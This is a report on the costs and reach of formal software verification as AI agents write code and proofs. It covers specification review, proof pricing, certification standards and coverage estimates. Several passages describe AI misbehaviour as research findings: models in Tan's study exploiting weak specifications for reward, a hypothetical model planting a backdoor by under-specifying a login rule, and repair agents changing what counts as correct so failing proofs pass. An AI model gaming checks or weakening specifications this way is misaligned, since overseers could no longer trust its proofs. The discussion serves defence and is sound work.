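A successful proof about a mutated program is conclusive, since it shows that the specification allows that program. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because the old loop invariant may only need adjusting. Tomb and Joshi at Amazon use a related method that doesn't require a new proof for each mutation. They determine which parts of the code the solver needed for its proof. The proof would still succeed if the other parts were replaced, so the specification doesn't constrain them.

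Mutation works poorly when the program is missing something. Heartbleed happened because OpenSSL never compared two lengths, so there was no comparison to mutate.

A solver can compare two independent specifications by trying to prove that each implies the other. A real difference means that at least one is wrong or that the requirement was ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both could contain the same mistake. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 reference specifications for review, and 36 of those appeared to have defects. After one of the 36 was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed to match it were equivalent to it.

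*Check that it can be satisfied.* A solver can look for an input that meets the precondition, which would expose the 3ˣ = 5 mistake. It can also check that every allowed input has an acceptable output. Take a bank transfer of m dollars, where s and s′ give each account's balance before and after:

```
s′(from)  =  s(from) − m
s′(to)    =  s(to) + m
```

If somebody transfers an amount m from an account to itself, the account's balance has to go down and up at the same time. No program can do that unless m is zero.

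*Prove a higher-level theorem about it.* Suppose the author avoids the contradiction by describing the transfer as two updates in order:

```
1.  set from's balance to  s(from) − m
2.  set to's balance to    s(to) + m
```

Both updates use the old balances, so when the accounts are the same, the second overwrites the first and the customer gains m dollars. A program can follow this specification exactly, but an attempt to prove that transfers never change the bank's total would fail. seL4's integrity proof tests its abstract specification in a similar way.

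### When one model writes everything

If one model writes the code, the specification and the tests, a misreading can go undetected because all three share it, as nearly happened with the swapped SSH key ingredients. A shared misreading also got past researchers who checked the payment software of a working restaurant. They used an emulator in place of the real payment service, but the emulator and the code contained the same misreading of the service's replies. One request to the payment company's own test system showed that a series of recovery steps could never run.

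The same researchers had seven models from two companies write specifications for the payment software. The models' reliability depended more on the required structure of the specification than on the choice of formal language.

A model that sees the code can also copy its bugs into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests this by having models specify programs with known bugs. A good specification should make verification fail. If verification succeeds, the model has either described the buggy behaviour as correct or written a specification too weak to expose it. The study proposes having the model work out the expected behaviour from the written requirement alone before it sees the code.

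Having a model review specifications catches only some of the faulty ones. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications (26%) that it had written itself. If a second reviewer independently missed the same share, about 7% of faulty specifications would pass both reviews. Models with similar training probably miss many of the same faults, so the real figure would be higher.

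Training can make the problem of weak specifications worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weaknesses in the specifications they were given instead of solving the problems. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, which raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A model that writes its own specifications can also introduce such weaknesses itself.

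A model that wanted to plant a flaw could leave room for it in the specification. Consider this requirement for a login system:

```
if the password is correct, the login succeeds
```

The specification "if the password is correct, the login succeeds" sounds reasonable, but a program that also accepts a secret second password satisfies it. The specification must add that the login succeeds *only* if the password is correct. Mutation testing would expose the missing condition, because a program that lets everybody in would also pass. A flaw in something the specification doesn't cover, such as timing, would be harder to find.

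Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a formal specification is the defence against such an author, because it defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. He also wants the verifier to be open source and separate from the AI's vendor, since a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

This is a good defence as long as the specification is independent. But the essay also suggests that users and AI write specifications together. If the AI that drafts the specification also writes the code, the defence depends on how carefully the user reads the draft. It would be safer if people or a different model wrote the specification before the code existed, and if the coding agent could not change it.

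### How much specification can people review?

A common rule of thumb for careful code review is a few hundred lines an hour. Formal specifications are denser, so reviewing them is slower. If one reviewer reads 50 lines an hour, for four hours a day and 200 days a year, they could read about 40,000 lines a year. How much code that covers depends on how long the specification is relative to the code.

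| Type of specification | Length relative to code | Code covered per reviewer each year |
|---|---|---|
| Like seL4's abstract specification | 56% | About 71,000 lines |
| Like Cedar's reference model | 10% | About 400,000 lines |
| "Never crashes" | One statement for every program | No limit from reading the statement |

At this speed, a reviewer could read seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification in about five weeks. Claude agents ported Bun's 535,000 lines in 11 days. One reviewer would need about 16 months to read a new specification for a program that size at Cedar's ratio, and seven and a half years at seL4's. Even if people could read five times faster, they couldn't keep up with full specifications for everything AI writes.

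They could keep up with a stable set of important components, because a specification needs another review only when the intended behaviour changes.

Some specifications will take much longer to write than their length suggests. Tan recounts that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one advanced theorem into Lean. Reviewers also have to know the subject. A doctor can judge whether a dose limit is right but probably can't read Lean, while a verification engineer may have the opposite problem. De Moura expects AI to explain specifications in plain language, which would let the doctor take part in the review. The doctor would then have to trust the explanation, unless somebody also ran the specification on doses the doctor chose.

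## When is a proof worth its cost?

Specification review is only one of the costs of a proof. Somebody also has to pay for writing the proof, and for repairing it when the code changes. A proof pays for itself if these costs come to less than the losses it prevents plus the testing and review it replaces:

```
C + Y·u  <  Y·(d + s)
```

C is the first cost of the proof, Y is the number of years the component stays in use, and u is the yearly upkeep. On the other side, d is the expected loss that the proof prevents each year, and s is the yearly cost of the testing and review it makes unnecessary. Only failures that the remaining tests would have missed count towards d. (The formula ignores interest, so it slightly flatters the proof, whose costs come early.)

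### What an AI-written proof costs

AI companies charge by the token. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists Opus 5.5's prices as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At these prices, the finished text of a proof costs very little. At an assumed 12 or so tokens per line, the 6.5 million lines that Chaudhuri and colleagues report for Signal would cost about $1,600, and the 180 million lines of no-crash proofs about $43,000, or $180 per entry point. Keles puts the no-crash project at a billion lines, so Claude may have written several times more than it kept.

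At every step, an agent rereads its instructions, the code and its earlier work, which the provider keeps in a cache and charges for at a lower rate. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that these cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic work. They cost $0.20 per million tokens with Opus 5.5, so an agent that takes 10,000 steps with 200,000 tokens in its cache rereads two billion tokens, for $400.

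Few projects publish token counts. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens, which would cost $120,000 at Opus 5.5's price, not counting cache reads. Anthropic used a research model, so its real cost was probably different. The essay *please measure verification burden* asks researchers to report how much effort a proof takes relative to the code, and suggests measuring this in tokens. It describes verification companies' estimates for human work as mostly anecdotes and rough guesses.

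Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) comes closest to a comparison between model versions, but it covers typical work, not proofs. It reports that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. The new model uses fewer tokens per task, and each token is cheaper. Cache reads became 60% cheaper and everything else 20% cheaper, so an agent that had spent half its budget on cache reads would save 40% from the price cuts alone.

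A subscription can also be enough for a large proof. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes producing more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle in three weeks on one subscription. Claude Fable 5 worked until it reached its usage limit, then a Claude Opus model continued from its notes. Traytel mostly told Claude to keep going. Claude was proving a theorem in financial mathematics and could follow the argument in the mathematicians' preprint. Verifying a program that may be incorrect, without such an argument to follow, could take much longer.

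Renting a processor core costs roughly 5 cents an hour, so even 50,000 core-hours of proof checking cost about $2,500. The delay can matter more than the money, because the AI agent has to wait for the checker to confirm whether a step worked.

The expert supervision a proof needs is harder to estimate than its other requirements. Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 27 working days with Claude's help. The estimate without AI was five to six months, about four or five times as long. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas, and reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

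*Growing Code and Proof Together* (2026), a podcast about a research paper, gives a far larger ratio. Experts took 9 to 12 months to build and verify Chapar, the key-value store, while an AI system did equivalent work in about ten hours of computing. But the original team also had to work out the specification and proof method, which the AI system could start from. The estimated saving of 20 to 40 times for the SPARK collection lies between these two ratios.

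*Specification review.* AI hasn't reduced this much, because people still have to read the specification.

### One component, two sets of costs

The dose controller and command filter in the infusion pump from the beginning of this report together had 8,000 lines of code. The table shows what a full functional proof of both would cost, assuming an expert costs $250,000 a year, or $125 an hour.

| | Before AI | 2026 | Where the numbers come from |
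|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labour | $2,500,000 | $167,000 | 10 person-years, scaled from seL4, and 8 person-months, scaled from xv6 |
| Tokens | None | $100,000 | Assumed: 1.5 billion output, 2 billion written to the cache, 300 billion read from it |
| Checking | $500 | $2,500 | Assumed: 10,000 and 50,000 core-hours |
| Specification review | $45,000 | $45,000 | Assumed: 4,500 lines, read four times at 50 lines an hour |
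| **First cost** | **$2,545,500** | **$314,500** | |
| Upkeep per year | $250,000 | $40,000 | Assumed |
| Testing and review replaced per year | $30,000 | $30,000 | Assumed |
| **Loss the proof must prevent per year, over ten years** | **$475,000** | **$41,000** | |

Suppose a dosing failure would cost $50 million in compensation and recalls. Before AI, the proof would have had to prevent one such failure every 105 years to break even. At 2026 costs, it would have to prevent only one every 1,200 years.

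The estimate scaled from xv6 is optimistic, because the two researchers on that project are leading specialists and its theorem is weaker than seL4's in some ways. If the experts needed three times as long, the proof would have to prevent about $75,000 of losses a year to be worth its cost, which is still less than a sixth of the old figure.

Labor accounts for two-thirds of the first cost in the 2026 column, so even free tokens would reduce it by less than a third. The cost of the testing and review that the proof replaces also matters more than it used to. If it were $72,000 a year instead of $30,000, the proof would pay for itself even if it prevented no failures.

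Proofs of larger programs are harder to justify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from AI-assisted attacks, assumes that proof effort grows with the square of the code's size. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, as seL4 roughly did, then 100,000 lines take 2,000. An AI that made the work ten times faster would cut that to 200, but splitting the program into ten components that engineers could verify separately would save as much without AI. The essay put the most plausible speed-ups over the next few years at 3 to 10 times, and several of the 2026 projects have already reported more.

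### What a code change does to a proof

The work needed to repair a proof depends on which of its statements a change to the program affects. If a developer finds a faster way to search for the smallest remaining item in selection sort, only the proof about the search needs to change, because the loop invariant doesn't depend on how the search works. If each round now also moves the largest remaining item to the back, the invariant needs new clauses about the back of the list, and the proof that each round preserves it needs redoing. If the program sorts customers by surname and those with the same surname must now stay in their original order, the specification changes too, and somebody has to review it.

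seL4's maintainers have seen the whole range. Local optimisations took little work to re-verify, but the single-use reply capability took 17% of the original proof effort. At that rate, six such changes would cost about as much as the first proof.

Agents seem well suited to the routine part of this work. Claude models from early 2026 or before handled the proof repair in Sergey's project and applied each new pattern to the other cases. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes ACDC, a system that fixes bugs in verified compilers and updates the correctness proofs to match. An earlier tool, Sisyphus, needed a person to fill in the key missing parts.

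ACDC's repairs can also change the formal meaning of the language the compiler translates. That meaning is part of the specification, so an agent could make a failing proof succeed by changing what counts as correct. A person should approve any such change. The agent in *Event-B Agent* (2026) repairs formal models of systems. It replays every proof after each change to prevent the simpler mistake of treating a proof about the old model as a proof about the new one.

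These projects were too short to show what it costs to keep a large proof up to date for ten years. The example's weakest number is therefore the $40,000 for upkeep, which covers 20 changes a year at $2,000 each. At the same cost per change, a proof would need to prevent only about $9,000 of losses a year for a component that changes once a quarter, but about $105,000 for one that changes every week. If the owner replaces the product after two years, there is also much less time to recover the initial cost of the proof.

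*The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) explains why Least Authority's auditors rarely attempt proofs about deployed code. An audit lasts a few weeks, and clients often bring early-stage code that changes frequently and lacks a precise specification. The auditors instead use formal tools to find possible bugs, which they then trace back to the real program.

### What the safety and security standards require

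Certification is one of the oldest reasons to pay for formal methods, but the main standards ask for less than people often assume.

| Standard | Position on formal proof |
|---|---|
| EN 50128, for European railways (EN 50716 since 2023) | Highly recommends formal methods at its two strictest safety levels, but accepts other approved combinations of techniques |
| DO-178C, for aircraft, with its supplement DO-333 | Permits proofs to replace some reviews and tests, but doesn't require them |
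| Common Criteria, for security products | At the top level, EAL7, requires a formal specification, a formal high-level design and a proof that they correspond |

None of them requires a proof about the finished code. EAL7 comes closest, but it requires proof only about the design, so seL4's proof goes well beyond it. Only a handful of products have reached EAL7, including "data diodes", which let data through a network link in one direction only. The level below, EAL6, requires a formal model of the product's security policy.

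DO-333 affects the economics more directly because it gives a manufacturer credit for a proof, which raises s in the formula. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380, under the previous version of the standard. The software still has to pass some tests on the real hardware, since a proof about source code can't show that the compiled program works on the aircraft's computer.

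### Where engineers already use proofs

Railways have one of the longest records of using formally proved software. Paris Métro Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its engineers developed the safety software using the B method, in which they turn an abstract model into code one refinement at a time and prove each step. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the method, counted 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Automated tools proved about 92% of these, and people spent 7.1 person-months on the rest. The engineers dropped unit testing for the proved code. In 2007 the line was still running the first version of the software, with no known bugs.

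Line 14's software had ten times as much code as seL4, but its manual proofs took a small fraction of the time. This comparison leaves out the work of writing the B models, which was large. But Line 14's engineers designed the software so that tools could prove most of it, and train control doesn't need the complicated pointer structures that a kernel needs. A company that plans for proof from the start can therefore save a lot of money even without AI.

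Verified code is most widely used in cryptography. Firefox has included verified code from the HACL* library since 2017, Chrome's cryptographic library contains verified elliptic-curve arithmetic, and the Linux kernel uses verified code for X25519 key exchange. In 2025 Python's developers replaced the default implementations of its standard hash functions with about 15,000 lines from HACL*. These components are small, their mathematical definitions rarely change, and one proof protects a huge number of users.

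Amazon's authorisation engine, which is separate from Cedar, decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services, about a billion times a second. Its engineers spent four years building a replacement in Dafny and proving that it met a formal specification of the old engine's behaviour. They deployed it in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. Amazon bears much of the cost of a failure and gains from the speed, so it didn't need a regulator to make the proof worthwhile.

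Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* makes a similar distinction for blockchains. The company sells verification but concludes that it isn't economical in most contexts. Proof is more attractive for shared infrastructure, such as cryptographic components and virtual machines, because every system built on that infrastructure depends on it.

### Will cheap proofs make verification mainstream?

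Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal proofs worth their cost. For most systems, Kleppmann argued, the expected cost of bugs had been lower than the cost of the proofs that would have removed them. The seL4 microkernel had taken half a person-day of proof work per line of code, and Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. AI lowers the cost of a proof and also raises its value, since people can stop reviewing AI-written code line by line if a checker has confirmed that it is correct. Kleppmann expected culture to become the limiting factor before long, because engineers would need time to realise that formal methods had become practical.

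The first part of the prediction has held up well. Looking back in November 2026, Keles concludes that AI has made formal verification mainstream, citing the many new companies and the heads of major coding tools who now discuss it. That is good evidence of interest and of many more proofs, but it doesn't show that most companies use proofs in the products they sell.

One obstacle is that the people who would pay for a proof often aren't the people it protects. Kleppmann also points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs. If the pump's maker had to pay only 5% of the $50 million, the proof would have to prevent one failure every 60 years, rather than one every 1,200, for the maker to break even. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and should shift some of these losses back to manufacturers.

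Open-source software has a form of the same problem. Suppose 1,000 companies each expect to lose $1,000 a year from bugs in a shared library. A proof that removed those bugs would be worth $1 million a year to them together, but none would pay $71,000 a year for it alone. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that cheaper proofs only partly solve this free-rider problem, and suggests that charitable funders pay for some proofs.

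Buyers also can't easily tell a full functional proof from a vacuous one. Keles argues that people used to trust the label "formally verified" because the work came from a few researchers with reputations to protect. AI has since multiplied the amount of software with that label, perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's guess. If buyers can't tell the difference, they have little reason to pay more for a full proof, and vendors have little reason to offer one.

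Even free verified software can go unused. A team spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections, but far more people use OpenSSL. The cyber-resilience essay says one reason is that miTLS offers programmers a different set of functions, so they would have to rewrite their applications to switch. Firefox had a smaller problem with HACL*, whose machine-generated code didn't match the project's style. Operators of power and water systems can be reluctant to install even urgent security patches, let alone a new program.

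These examples all replace existing software, but AI makes it easier to verify libraries that people already use, as in the Signal and no-crash proofs. Maintainers still have to accept any patches, and many distrust AI-written code. They may be more willing to accept a patch if they helped write the specification, because they can then judge the patch by what it provably does.

The owner also has to keep the proof up to date as the software changes. If developers add an urgent feature and leave the proof for later, users will soon be running an unverified version, and they won't be able to tell from the product that the guarantee has lapsed.

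## What fraction of high-stakes software could receive proof-level assurance?

Nobody has measured how much high-stakes software has a machine-checked proof, and nobody seems to have forecast how much could get one. The estimate below rests on assumed values. Its middle figures for the next ten years are that full functional proofs could cover about 3% of high-stakes code and proofs of single properties about 13%. Proofs could rule out roughly 10% to 20% of expected harm. All of these figures are very uncertain.

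### What people have counted

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest thing to a census of formally verified software in use. A literature search and a questionnaire sent to many programming communities produced 65 candidate systems, and the survey covers 32 of them.

The sizes Huang and colleagues list add up to about 1.6 million lines, or 4% of the length of the Linux kernel. That total excludes four systems with no listed size and the Quark browser, whose code is nearly all unproved. Some entries, such as CompCert's, inflate the total by including lines of proof. The total also misses some verified software, because companies don't always publish such work and the newest project in the survey began in 2021. The survey contains no healthcare software, AI software or desktop applications. Many of the projects that Huang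 and colleagues first selected were research efforts, which their developers abandoned soon after finishing them.

*New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) cites an estimate that formal methods reach less than 1% of commercial software projects. It also estimates that about 5,000 people worldwide used them regularly, assuming that 35% of embedded-software projects inspect their code formally and that a fifth of those also use formal methods. Neither figure was measured, and "formal methods" includes much work that never leads to a proof about finished code.

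In *Towards making formal methods normal*, Google researchers Reid, Church and colleagues (2020) set a target of increasing the adoption of formal methods a hundredfold within a decade, through tools that are worth a developer's time every week. A hundredfold increase from 1% of projects would reach all of them, so they presumably had a much lower starting point in mind.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* comes closer to a forecast, but of program size rather than coverage. If effort grows with the square of code size, L lines took P person-years, and AI makes the work k times faster, then a budget of B person-years is enough for

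```
n  =  L · √(k · B / P)   lines
```

The essay takes L and P from seL4 (10,000 lines and 20 person-years) and sets B at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort of writing Linux. The formula gives about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold AI speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold one. The essay rounds these down to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million.

Even the middle limit is high enough to include some very widely used programs, such as the database SQLite (156,000 lines), the download library libcurl (149,000) and Linux's built-in hypervisor KVM (150,000). It excludes Linux as a whole (40 million lines) and Chrome (50 million). But the square law is based on a single kernel, and it matters less for software that splits into separate parts, like the 123 libraries in Claude's no-crash project.

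### The formula and the weights

To estimate the fraction, divide high-stakes software into classes, work out the covered share of each, and add up the results:

```
F  =  sum over classes of   w · s · p · a
```

- w is the weight of the class, as a share of all high-stakes software;
- s is the share of its behaviour that somebody can specify;
- p is the share of that which is provable at acceptable cost;
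- a is the share of that whose owners would adopt the proof and maintain it.

The estimates cover the next ten years. The low values of p assume that AI agents get no better at proofs than they were in late 2026, and the high values assume that writing a proof costs almost nothing. The middle estimate uses the midpoint of every range.

When we count by expected harm, we also multiply by r, the share of the harm from proved code that the proof rules out, as we did for the infusion pump. Even a full functional proof has an r below 1.

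All the weights below are assumptions. The sizes are there to show why they differ so much.

| Class | Known sizes, in lines | w by lines (assumed) | w by components (assumed) | w by harm (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and protocols | HACL* 31,000; libcurl 149,000 | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Operating systems, hypervisors and browsers | KVM 150,000; Linux 40 million; Chrome 50 million | 10% | 15% | 30% |
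| Flight, rail and power control | Sizewell B reactor protection 150,000; Lockheed C-130J aircraft 350,000 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medical devices | No good figure | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Finance and administration | Toyota's COBOL 40 million | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Systems containing learned models | No good figure | 7% | 10% | 15% |

Finance and administration software dominates the count by lines because every bank and ministry has its own programs, while millions of machines share one Linux. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Amazon used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota alone, as many as the Linux kernel has. Operating systems get the largest weight by harm because an attacker who controls one controls everything that runs on it.

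### Full functional correctness

Every range in this table is assumed except the last column, which follows from the others.

| Class | s | p | a | r | Share of the class covered: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and protocols | 0.6–0.9 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | 12%, 34%, 73% |
| Operating systems, hypervisors and browsers | 0.4–0.7 | 0.05–0.4 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.4%, 4%, 14% |
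| Flight, rail and power control | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3–0.7 | 8%, 23%, 50% |
| Medical devices | 0.4–0.7 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.4–0.8 | 2%, 8%, 22% |
| Finance and administration | 0.05–0.25 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.1%, 1%, 5% |
| Systems containing learned models | 0.05–0.2 | 0.3–0.7 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.2%, 2%, 6% |

The midpoints for cryptography, for example, are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.7, and their product is 0.34. Cryptography has a weight of 1%, so it contributes about a third of a percentage point to the count by lines.

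Published standards define most cryptography and protocol software, and browsers and Linux already use verified code for parts of it. Proof is the smallest factor. In Philipp's collection of AI-written security software, about a third of the lines belong to protocol programs with no functional proof.

*Operating systems, hypervisors and browsers.* Proof is the smallest factor here too, mostly because these systems are so large. A proof about C code also needs an agreed formal definition of C, which is still far off. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) gives an example from the GCC compiler, where one part assumes that it matters how a program obtained a memory address, while another treats addresses as plain numbers. These assumptions allow different optimisations, so no single definition fits both. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think researchers can catch up, but each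 success so far has taken a substantial group many years.

Engineers often write flight, rail and power control code so that tools can analyse it, which makes p high. Specification is the smallest factor, because whether a command is right depends on the aircraft or reactor as well as the software. The value of r is low because the requirements themselves can be wrong, as in the 737 MAX crashes.

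Buyers could increase the use of formal methods in this class of software. Shull (2026) quotes a US Senate committee that wants the Defense Department to develop a strategy for formal methods because, according to the committee, they can prove that software has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

A medical device's dose controller is about as easy to specify as a braking controller, and is often smaller. But hardly any device makers seem to use proofs, so low adoption reduces the fraction more than any other factor.

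*Finance and administration.* Specification is the smallest factor, partly because the rules are often as long as the program. Another reason, according to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, is that the specification of older software is scattered across emails, bug reports and tweets that an AI agent never sees. Its users may not know everything it does either.

COBOL makes proofs harder as well. The developers of a COBOL compiler for GCC warn that a compiler for the pure 1985 standard wouldn't compile most existing COBOL, because every vendor added its own extensions. The cyber-resilience essay mentions a 1990s formal definition of the language whose creators said it applied to only 40% of COBOL.

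For systems containing learned models, specification is again the smallest factor, and r is also low because most of the harm comes from the model's decisions, which people usually can't specify.

### Single properties

In this run, s is 1 in every class because "no run-time errors" needs no specification of what a program is for. The proofs can also include a few program-specific properties, such as "no connection succeeds without a valid signature". The ranges are again assumed.

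| Class | p | a | r | Share of the class covered: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography and protocols | 0.6–0.9 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.4–0.7 | 36%, 56%, 81% |
| Operating systems, hypervisors and browsers | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–0.7 | 2%, 14%, 36% |
| Flight, rail and power control | 0.7–0.9 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.1–0.4 | 35%, 56%, 81% |
| Medical devices | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 12%, 30%, 54% |
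| Finance and administration | 0.2–0.7 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 2%, 9%, 21% |
| Systems containing learned models | 0.4–0.8 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 | 8%, 21%, 40% |

If a full specification isn't required, adoption becomes the smallest factor for control software, medical devices, finance and learned systems. Proof and adoption limit coverage equally in cryptography, while proof is still slightly smaller than adoption for operating systems.

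The values of r are highest for cryptography and operating systems, where attackers exploit memory errors. In finance, a program that never crashes can still pay the wrong person. Proving a more specific property can help, as Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* shows for a blockchain. Its engineers proved that if the network accepts a transaction, the sender will be able to pay at least the processing fee when the transaction runs. Otherwise, one sender who couldn't pay could stop a whole block of transactions from being processed. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and Category Labs thinks it would take less than one with today's agents. However, the proof is about a model of the software, and somebody had to realise that this property mattered.

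### The result

| Count | Full functional proofs: low, middle, high | Single properties: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| By lines | 0.5%, 3%, 8% | 4%, 13%, 28% |
| By components | 2%, 6%, 16% | 9%, 20%, 37% |
| By expected harm | 2%, 7%, 20% | 3%, 10%, 25% |

In the middle estimates, proofs of single properties cover almost five times as many lines of code as full functional proofs, but rule out only about one and a half times as much harm.

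The low and high figures are extremes, since each assumes that every factor is at the same end of its range. The true fraction is probably nearer the middle, unless the ranges are wrong. The estimates depend most on the weight given to cryptography. It is assigned 15% of the harm but accounts for nearly half of the middle estimate for single properties and more than half of the middle estimate for full proofs. If its weight were 5%, the middle estimate would fall from 10% to 8% for single properties and from 7% to 5% for full proofs.

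If better AI provers could prove anything that people can specify, at no cost (p = 1 everywhere), the model's middle estimates by harm would rise from 7% to 14% for full proofs and from 10% to 18% for single properties. If every owner also adopted the proofs, the estimates would reach 31% and 38%. The rest of the harm comes from behaviour that nobody has specified, or from failures that the proofs don't address.

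This calculation probably understates what owners could achieve, because it spreads the harm evenly over the code in each class. The infusion pump from the beginning had 70% of its expected harm in 4% of its lines, and its makers would start with those lines. Suppose the most dangerous tenth of the code in every class causes half of the harm. A simple model of this replaces s·p with (s·p)^0.3, since 0.1^0.3 is about 0.5. The middle estimates then rise to 16% for full proofs and 15% for single properties. This assumes that the dangerous code is also the code that people can specify and prove, which seems likely for an operating-system kernel but much less likely for a learned model that steers a car.

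### Protecting a large system with a small core

Proofs can also reduce the harm from code that has no proof. A small verified core can limit what the rest of the system can do.

With isolation, a proved core gives each unproved part access only to the data and devices it needs. Quark, the browser that Huang and colleagues describe, runs each tab in a separate process that can reach everything else only through a small kernel. The kernel's 859 lines of code are proved in Coq, and the WebKit engine that draws the pages has 969,109 unproved lines. Even if an attacker takes over WebKit in one tab, the proof guarantees that the tab can't interfere with other tabs, read other sites' cookies or fake the address bar.

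The Quark browser took its developers less than a year of work. It loaded ten popular websites 24% more slowly than plain WebKit because its parts have to communicate through the kernel. The proof covers about 0.1% of the browser's lines of code, but that percentage is a very poor measure of how much the proof protects.

Proofs about components also depend on isolation. If all the infusion pump's components share memory, a bug in its unproved Wi-Fi code could overwrite the dose. The proof about the dose controller assumes this can't happen, and a kernel like seL4 can guarantee that it can't.

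In the *checked outputs* approach, an unproved program calculates an answer and a small proved program checks it before anybody uses it. FloVer, another system in the survey, does this for rounding errors. In one example, a program adds 331.4 to a reading between −100 and 100. An unproved analyser works out that the result lies between 231.4 and 431.4, with a rounding error of at most about 10⁻¹³. FloVer checks both claims, and its own proof guarantees that any bounds it accepts are correct, so the analyser can be as complicated as its developers like. The approach works only if checking is much easier than calculating, and it can't produce a good answer when the unproved program fails to find one.

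*Run-time monitors.* A monitor watches the system and takes over before it does something dangerous. Suppose a learned model drives a car. A monitor could let the model drive as long as

```
d  >  v·t + v² / (2b)
```

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and v is the highest speed the car could reach before the next check. The time t covers the wait until that check and the delay before the brakes act, and b is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. At 20 metres per second, with t at half a second and b at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If the obstacle is closer than that, a simple program applies the brakes. The proof covers only the monitor and the braking program, so nobody has to specify how the model should drive.

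The protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, is a monitor that doesn't run the reactor but shuts it down if something goes wrong. Over four and a half years, a team that grew from 15 to 95 people compared the system's code with a mathematical specification, one procedure at a time. They raised about 2,000 comments. About 40% of these led to small changes in the specification or further checks, and none revealed a major fault. The work took 250 person-years for 150,000 lines, so a monitor can be large and take a lot of work to check. The station also has a second protection system built from magnetic circuits, which a software error can't disable.

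### The HACMS helicopter

The best-known test of a verified core came from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2012. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. When the programme began, professional hackers working for DARPA could easily take over the helicopter's computers.

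The engineers first put the existing Linux system into a virtual machine on top of seL4. Then they split it into several virtual machines, so that the camera software, for example, could no longer reach the flight functions. Finally, they moved the most critical parts out of Linux and ran them directly on seL4. They did not rewrite all the software, and most of the code on board never had a full functional proof.

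In a 2015 trial, the hackers had six weeks and started with control of one Linux virtual machine, which is more access than most attackers would have. They could crash that virtual machine, but they couldn't get out of it or disturb the flight functions. In February 2017, the helicopter flew itself around a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed under control and the pilot never had to intervene.

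HACMS is good evidence that a verified kernel can contain a determined attacker on a real vehicle, and that engineers can add one to an existing system. It is weaker evidence about how often the method would succeed, because one team of hackers failed within a limited time, and today's AI agents can search for flaws much faster than people could in 2015. It is also unclear from the trial how much of the security came from the seL4 proof and how much from separating the software into parts, which an unproved kernel can also do. The proof's main advantage is that the attacker can't count on finding a bug in the kernel.

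### What a core can't contain

A proved core can keep unproved code from accessing what it shouldn't, but it can't make that code do its own job correctly. If a payroll program calculates the wrong tax, isolating it protects other programs but not the employees. A compromised browser tab can still steal whatever the user types into it.

The code that identifies the user is sometimes outside the verified core. CoSMed, a small social-media platform in the survey, has a kernel proved to show people only the posts they are allowed to see, but its login page is in an unproved outer layer. Someone who got past the login check could log in as another user and read everything that user can read, even though the theorem about the kernel would still be true.

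A core also depends on its inputs. The driving monitor fails if the sensor reports 80 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away. Its calculated braking distance can also be wrong on ice. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that used the same faulty sensor would have accepted the flight software's commands.

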